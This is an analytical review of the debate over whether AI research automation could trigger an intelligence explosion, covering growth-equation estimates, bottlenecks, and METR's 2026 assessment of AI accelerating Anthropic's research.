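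An explosion could happen even if ideas get harder to find, as they probably do. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, but also doubles the number of automated researchers. Then each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much work, it would take a quarter longer than the last, and progress would slow. Which happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think the rate makes an explosion less likely, and the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

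Whether bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion depends largely on how much of AI research can't be automated. Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, because if a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. But a process running ten times faster would make ten years of progress in one, which Chan and colleagues would count as an explosion. If half of AI research couldn't be automated, it could at most double in speed, which wouldn't be an explosion by Thorstad's standard or theirs.

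He also points to physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and factories cost billions of dollars. This was a strong objection to forecasts like Kurzweil's, which relied on ever better hardware, but it is weaker against an intelligence explosion driven by better software on existing chips. Physical limits guarantee that growth will end, but not that it will end near the human level.

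Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Researchers found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially, and said nobody had given a plausible one.

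One measure of AI ability now appears to be growing exponentially. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. According to Williams, this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Task length isn't the same as intelligence, but neither is a chess rating. On the chess scale, every extra 400 points also multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale, and this makes the objection that AI progress is only linear much weaker than it first appears.

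### How well Thorstad answers the believers

Thorstad's case is stronger when he criticises the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's third premise requires design ability to keep pace with intelligence. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. As Thorstad says, this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It is also not obvious that Turing's talent for design was only slightly better than average, or that the machines he designed could design anything.

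In Bostrom's equation, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further progress. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposed that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He based this on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treated as the product of roughly constant effort. But by one economic estimate, difficulty was rising, with each doubling requiring 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

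Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version, using estimates of the returns to machine learning research. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but a rapid and dangerous rise in capabilities as credible.

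When the paper was discussed online, a reader objected that running two copies of one AI system is not like hiring two researchers with different ideas and training. The reply used the example of copying Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies would start out identical but could retrain and work on different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but predicted that a whole company of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Both points seem right to me within limits, so the disagreement is over how many copies it would take for groupthink to become a problem.

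### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after a company has built a powerful system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they wanted an alternative to the view of AI as something like a new species, and that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

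They argue that people and organisations have to change how they work before a new capability has much effect, and that they do this slowly. In a conversation that O'Reilly published, Narayanan gave the example of ChatGPT, where fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users were using the more capable reasoning models on a given day. He didn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. This version of the objection disputes that society would change as fast as the technology, but it doesn't deny that recursive self-improvement could happen or be powerful.

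Narayanan has since become more cautious. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. This is a significant concession, because people who expect an intelligence explosion predict just such a discontinuity. He still maintained that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

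In September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing, Narayanan also questioned the loop's strength. He wrote that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He also thinks this human bottleneck keeps people in control, and that regulators should focus on fully closed loops that would remove it.

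The software example is good evidence that automating coding doesn't necessarily automate progress. But slow adoption elsewhere can do little to slow the loop of AI improving AI, since an AI company can start using its new model the day it is finished. Some of AI's effects also don't depend on institutions adopting it. AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software this year, and a single attacker is enough to exploit one.

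The need for physical experiments may be a harder obstacle to overcome. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who differ only in how often they pick the most promising idea to test. When each test took a hundred times longer, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even a researcher who always picked the most promising idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. The result partly follows from Luuk's assumption that cleverer researchers can't invent quicker tests. Luuk also accepts that the obstacle is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The need for experiments is therefore a better argument against sudden breakthroughs in medicine or manufacturing than against an intelligence explosion in software.

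### Middle positions in November 2026

Williams calls his view "responsible AI scepticism". He attributes three predictions for the next few years to believers: AI will automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. He sympathises with the sceptics, partly because changes this large and fast are very rare. But he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments show only that believers are wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement could be slower than believers expect, and superintelligence more uneven, but events could still move in the direction they predict. He concludes that even sceptics should take the possibility seriously when making collective decisions.

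Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks people use "recursive self-improvement" for two things. In weak recursion, a technology helps produce more and better versions of itself, as railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball considers METR's report undeniably good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion there, because people probably still decide what the AI systems should work on.

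This distinction helps determine who is in control, but not how fast progress will be. If AI did 95% of the work and humans did the rest at their usual speed, research could run up to twenty times faster and still count as weak recursion. Ball says weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than anyone has seen. He supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and opposes handing control of development to AI, but he would not ban the use of AI to improve AI. His employer would lose a great deal from such a ban, though his argument doesn't depend on that.

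Noah Smith doubts that it matters as much as people think whether AI progress explodes or stays steady. He points out that nobody calls the last three years of AI progress in mathematics an intelligence explosion, yet at that steady pace AI would soon be superhuman in most domains. If an explosion is possible, slowing progress by half might only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Smith also questions whether smooth progress in AI means smooth change in the economy, because industries tend to adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough, and their productivity then rises quickly for a while.

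Smith argues persuasively that ordinary progress would be disruptive enough. But he also says that if progress is steady, a slowdown might give alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, time to catch up, while an explosion would leave it behind at once. If he is right, the difference between steady progress and an explosion matters a great deal, even if both end with equally powerful machines.

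## Whether self-improvement outruns diminishing returns

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that AI research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, but they disagree about whether automation would add researchers faster than the problems get harder. Economists model this with a standard equation, and most of the numbers the two sides quote are estimates of terms in it.

### The growth equation

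Let A be software efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^β

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what a company gains from having more researchers at once. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it lower, because people duplicate each other's work and need time to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same staff makes progress about a quarter more slowly each time A doubles.

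The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If research labour, L, grows steadily, the extra researchers raise the growth rate of software efficiency, A, while harder problems lower it. These effects cancel out when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. If both have grown fairly steadily in the past, dividing the growth rate of A by that of L gives an estimate of r.

Better software doesn't create more human researchers, so a high r doesn't cause runaway progress while humans do the research. But with full automation, the number of automated researchers, and so L, grows in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

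Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 12 months and λ is 0.6. Then r is 1.5 if β is 0.4, and 0.8 if β is 0.75.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.3 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 30.6 months |
| First ten doublings together | 70 months | 200 months |
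| First twenty doublings together | 87 months | 767 months |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. Any number of doublings takes no more than about 93 months in total, so A becomes infinite in less than eight years. With r at 0.8, software keeps improving forever, but the first twenty doublings take almost 64 years.

No software can become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually drop below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The example also assumes that full automation happens all at once, that λ and β stay constant, that experiments need no extra compute or data, and that every improvement is put to use as soon as it is found.

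It also treats a better AI system as equivalent to more AI systems, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates efficiency gains, which let AI do more work on tasks it can already do, from capability gains, which let it do new tasks.

### Estimates of r

Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, which counts against Bostrom's model. That is about four doublings of effort, while chip density doubled more than twenty times over the same decades, so r was about 5. They measured effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower. If better chips had automatically brought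 proportionately more chip designers and equipment, progress would have accelerated.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's argument from rising costs is weaker for the same reason. In the summary on Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they show that each unit of it has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion after full automation requires only that β be smaller than λ, and rising costs don't show whether it is.

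The resources needed for further progress also depend on how progress is measured. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that gaining one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes roughly 15% more effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by software efficiency. Each additional point on a scale like that would tend to require more resources than the last, even if ideas did not become harder to find.

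Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill approximated research labour by counting the different authors who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges were much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, with only the last entirely above 1.

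Chan and colleagues average these results to forecast that progress will become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The average λ is 1.40 and the average β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster.

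Those averages give an r of about 1.4, slightly lower than the 1.5 in the worked example, where a tenfold acceleration takes 83 months. r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β affects how sharply. That gap is 0.39 in the forecast and 0.2 in the example. The forecast also starts from a much shorter doubling time.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe if taken literally, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never hindered each other. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged but delay the tenfold acceleration from about 17 months to about 32. The weak evidence for r therefore supports the forecast's direction more than its speed.

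Growing compute may explain the high figure. AI companies were buying many more chips during the years the data cover, and it is easy to credit researchers with gains that came from the chips. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, also bring large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high for a period when compute stayed fixed.

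Counting authors causes errors in either direction. If efficiency doubled three times while the number of authors doubled twice, r would be 1.5. But if researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and the true workforce doubled four times, r would be only 0.75. An author count also misses company researchers who don't publish.

Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the first stage of training, including better software tools for the finished model. They also measure how efficiently companies train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently companies can run them. Economists have tested the equation on industries that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds for growth many times faster, particularly when some problems have to be solved in order.

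### Why the loop was not yet self-sustaining

A value of r above 1 matters most after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the self-improvement loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: how much research effort raises software efficiency, how much software efficiency raises a model's capability, and how much a more capable model adds to research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

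They set the first at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third comes from the link between compute and the Epoch index, where roughly 15% more efficiency adds one point. These two values determine the threshold. If a one-point improvement in a model increases research effort by 15%, that effort raises efficiency by another 15%, which adds another point. If research effort increases by less than 15%, each gain is smaller than the last.

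One point is a small improvement, equal to the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. To estimate how much a point adds to productivity, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or three-fifths of the threshold.

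The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Research also needs compute, so doubling engineers' productivity does not double the speed of research.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The assumption that software efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold annual gain across the whole training process. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

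The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold. The economists do think the return has been increasing. Their calculation reasonably suggests that the loop was probably too weak over the whole period, but it can't show how strong it was by the end.

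Comparing the two sides' numbers gives another reason to distrust them. Counting labour alone should give a lower r than counting labour and compute together, because it leaves out some of what produces progress. But Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for labour alone are higher than the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use for all inputs. The difference might arise because the two calculations cover different fields, years and measures of progress, but they can't both be good guides to what would happen after automation.

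### Loops through hardware and the economy

Progress in other fields and economic growth can help software sustain an explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes researchers in others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. The model's only condition for explosive growth is that these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

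Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software raises the monthly progress from software research by 0.7%, and a 1% improvement in hardware raises it by another 0.4%. Suppose also that hardware research gains 0.7% from better hardware and 0.4% from better software. Neither sector can accelerate alone, because its monthly progress grows by less than its level of technology. But if both technologies improve by 1%, each sector's monthly progress rises by 1.1%, and growth speeds up.

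Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming that software research was fully automated and that 5% of the work in other sectors was too. Growth in the model became infinite within six years. This result is much stronger than an argument about software alone, because it requires so little automation in other sectors. However, the six years are counted from when software research is fully automated, not from today.

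Some of the economic loop already exists inside AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. But the companies currently depend largely on outside investors rather than revenue, so the loop also depends on investors' expectations. Ideas can also spread between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations that share improvements. In this model, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation is, so measurements from one company could underestimate the total effect.

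Hardware feedback loops are slow, however, because developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making process could take decades. This delay is easy to overlook in a model that treats progress as continuous.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In a continuous equation, A can rise to infinity by a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this can't happen in a step-by-step process, where each improvement takes time to produce the next, unless that time approaches zero quickly enough.

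He calls this the generation time. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. An asymptote requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, so the generation times must have a finite sum, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. Adding the same amount in every generation is then enough.

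In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described how self-improvement could accelerate without limit. If AI systems doubled computer speeds themselves, each doubling would make them twice as fast and halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and the machines would be infinitely fast after four years. This result depends on the assumption that nothing limits how quickly people or machines can design and manufacture the next chip.

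The generation time is different from the doubling time. Suppose a company trains a new model every three months, and successive models multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to under two weeks. After a year, software is 32,768 times as efficient, but its efficiency is still finite and would remain so at any later date.

In the worked example with r at 1.5, the problem appears after ten doublings, at month 70. Software is then about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling should take three months, as long as some current training runs. If a company can't complete the loop in less than three months, and each new generation only doubles efficiency, then efficiency would keep doubling every three months instead of speeding up further. By month 93, when the original equation reaches infinity, efficiency would have doubled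 between 17 and 18 times in all, to roughly 200,000 times its starting level.

If each generation could bring more than a doubling, growth might still accelerate without any asymptote. Ord considers this middle range, faster than exponential but never infinite on any date, much more likely than the continuous equations suggest. (He also uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so the same example has an r of 1.2 in his notation.)

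Ord's result rules out very little of what people fear, because an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it doesn't need a vertical asymptote. Ord thinks growth could plausibly begin at human speed, then accelerate as automation shortened the self-improvement loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would continue at a much faster steady rate and eventually level off.

Ord also shows why early measurements may not settle the question. Growth that rose from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue in that pattern forever without an asymptote, but someone using the standard equation might conclude that one was coming. We can't infer the returns at a much higher level of technology from the returns at today's level, and a small error near the threshold could reverse the prediction.

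Some measures can even reach infinity without an intelligence explosion. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite, but its accuracy would only have reached 100%. It might still be unable to do anything outside those tasks.

### The bottlenecks

A shortage of compute for experiments could keep a large automated workforce waiting. More efficient software would let a company run the same experiment with less compute, but the company would also use that efficiency to train more powerful models. If useful tests have to grow in proportion to those models, the company could run no more tests than before. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, this would rule out an explosion from software alone.

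Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But experiments are a large part of the work. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The economists also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the level of training compute. A company that had reached that level would gain nothing from a new algorithm until it bought more chips.

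A company could best test how much AI research depends on compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring nearly as much progress as doubling both, experimental compute is not much of a bottleneck. Measuring algorithmic progress at several sizes of model would show how far small experiments can be trusted. METR's conclusion, quoted on Noahpinion, that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is about a change in the growth rate, not how much research depends on compute.

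A lack of data may limit progress in some fields but not in others. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Training on problems with checkable answers has partly removed this limit in mathematics and programming, and may do so in AI research. But biology often requires real-world tests, which are slower and more expensive.

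An acceleration could therefore stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its broader, economically useful abilities improve much less. The software loop would continue because it depends only on skill at improving algorithms. Their model also allows for discoveries that improve the broader abilities too, such as an algorithm that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

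Researchers could assess whether the shortage of human data matters by training models only on tasks with checkable answers, then testing them on work such as legal judgement or medical research. Large gains there would suggest that the shortage is less serious than it looks. If the gains stayed in mathematics and code, self-improvement would be more likely to be limited to such fields. Companies could also help by reporting what they spend on data, but those figures alone wouldn't show whether the shortage matters.

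As Thorstad argued, tasks that resist automation limit how fast the whole process can go. That limit rises as AI takes over more of the work, which is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Their result doesn't show that automation will advance that quickly, and a few tasks, perhaps including choosing what to study, could remain human for a long time.

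Even if humans did none of the work, AI might improve some parts of the software much more than others. Suppose a model spends half its compute on each of two necessary processes, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Overall efficiency rises to only about 1.8 times its original level, and it can't more than double however much that process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. A spurt could look like the start of an explosion at first, then stop.

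To measure this bottleneck, outsiders would need to know which tasks people at AI companies still do, how long those tasks take, and whether the list is getting shorter. The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute, as Narayanan's software example shows. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report the share of technical advances that AI produces and how well it performs on real training problems. Interviews with staff about where AI still fails and randomised trials of how much a better model speeds up research would also help.

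Long training runs limit the pace of self-improvement most when the rest of the process is fast. A company can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though it is unclear how far that can go. It can also use better algorithms to train a model of the same ability in less time. But a company that doubles its training efficiency can't get the full benefit of both finishing an equally capable model in half the time and spending the usual time on a more capable one.

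Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for later training on checkable tasks. Interpreting those figures would also require knowing how much each new model improves. If generation time fell from three months to three weeks and each generation still brought as large a gain, training time would not be much of an obstacle, but it would be if companies shortened generations only by accepting smaller gains.

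## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge how much AI speeds up AI research mostly from figures that AI companies published about themselves. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study based on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's AI research has doubled and that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting material, and data from other companies suggest a slower pace.

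### Anthropic's own figures

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic also said that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Nobody has audited these figures, and they came out days after the company filed to go public.

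Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, estimated what the increase implies for research. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, every standard economic model he tried puts the gain in a researcher's total output above twofold. For example, if coding counts for half of research output in the simplest such model, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output, the square root of eight. The assumption about quality is the weak point, because an AI model may write ten lines where a careful engineer would write three, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

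Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning it does the work from start to finish under human supervision. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that this share rose from almost nothing in early 2026 to about a quarter in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates. The share is also a poor guide to speed, since a company could give AI the easiest quarter of its work and barely move faster.

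### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their list of what Anthropic showed them, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code teams produced, and spending on AI agents. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 people. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR. That probably helped METR understand the data, but it also makes the study less independent than an audit.

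The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores rise faster after about October 2025, and METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one.

Anthropic had given a lower figure, 1.7, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew these as Models 2, 3 and 4, and they finished training between July and October.

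News reports give different ranges of uncertainty for METR's result because METR published several, each for a different purpose.

| Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, compared with before |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Results from analysing the tests in other ways |
| 1.4 times | The result when METR includes other companies' models |
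| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's overall judgement of where the true figure might be |

The second and third rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Only the last row belongs with METR's headline conclusion. Its range is informal, since METR wrote only that it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near either end. At a speedup of 1.3, a year of work brings about 16 months of progress at the old pace, and at 3 it brings three years.

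### Ruling out compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic certainly used more compute in 2026 than in 2025, but its compute was already growing before October 2025. Steady exponential growth in compute brings steady gains on an index like this one, so compute could have caused the acceleration only if its growth rate had increased. METR could check for such an increase because it had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas.

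The increase in training compute would have had to be very large. Suppose training compute and software efficiency had each been tripling every year. Effective compute would then grow ninefold a year, and the score would rise by about 16 points a year, using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 15% more effective compute per point. To double that gain while software efficiency kept tripling, training compute would have to grow 27-fold a year. Anyone with access to the company's records could hardly miss such an increase.

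This leaves other possible causes, including a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But Rodriguez argues that these causes can't explain why the faster pace has lasted so long, while Anthropic's use of AI has kept growing.

The public evidence for the 80% figure is fairly thin. Staff described large gains in interviews, and one said some very promising research directions came about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Researchers also reported early signs of Claude doing major research on its own in several parts of the training process, though it still helps mostly as an assistant. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours unaided.

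METR thinks other causes were important at exactly that point, which weakens the timing as evidence. The 80% figure therefore depends mostly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. It is also a share of the acceleration, not of the research. If Anthropic's pace doubled, AI would account for 80% of the increase, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, AI adds only about a third of the old pace.

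### Why staff reports of a twelvefold gain are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than this. In October, those using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that.

METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and people put little effort into them. A speedup for one person also doesn't speed up the company by the same amount, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and pointed to its own research on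 how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Researchers had also doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such a gain as one where Anthropic would value its current AI help as much as having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast. The speedup would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes such a large gain as very unlikely.

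Doubling progress for the whole company would nevertheless require a large gain for individuals. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that progress comes from training compute as well as from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

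Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute keeps growing as before, researchers' effective labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Doubling the pace therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary gain keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that it is tenfold today, which she compares to researchers getting ten days for every day that passes outside.

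Ten is close to the 12 that staff report, but the agreement shouldn't count for much, because the plausible range is wide enough to give some support to almost any number from a staff poll. Cotra herself says that much higher or lower figures are plausible. Suppose algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, ignoring the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Researchers need to be only 3.7 times as productive if labour matters more than experiments, with a weight of 0.7, but 21 times as productive if labour's weight is 0.3.

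### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR accepts that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them.

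Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

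The argument about helping rivals is reasonable if METR is right about the acceleration, but a company with valuable secrets would make it either way. That makes METR's independence more important. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR has also criticised Anthropic. It concluded in May that the company's risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and in November that the August report understated how much progress had accelerated.

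Anthropic has financial reasons to welcome METR's finding, as critics like Salvaggio point out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October share-offering document as making "closing the loop" the core of its business plan. But Anthropic also has a reason to resist the finding, because its safety policy requires expensive new precautions once AI doubles the pace of its progress.

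### Did one large model cause the change?

Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs often bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line through scores on both sides of a jump will be too steep. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. (This is a separate calculation from the one that gives 1.4 when other companies' models are included.)

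Ord's point is compatible with METR's conclusion about compute. A company's training compute can follow its long-run trend even if one very large run comes after a series of smaller ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the Mythos jump, similarly suggested that if Anthropic's compute was temporarily above trend, later models might fall back to a slower pace, though perhaps not all the way.

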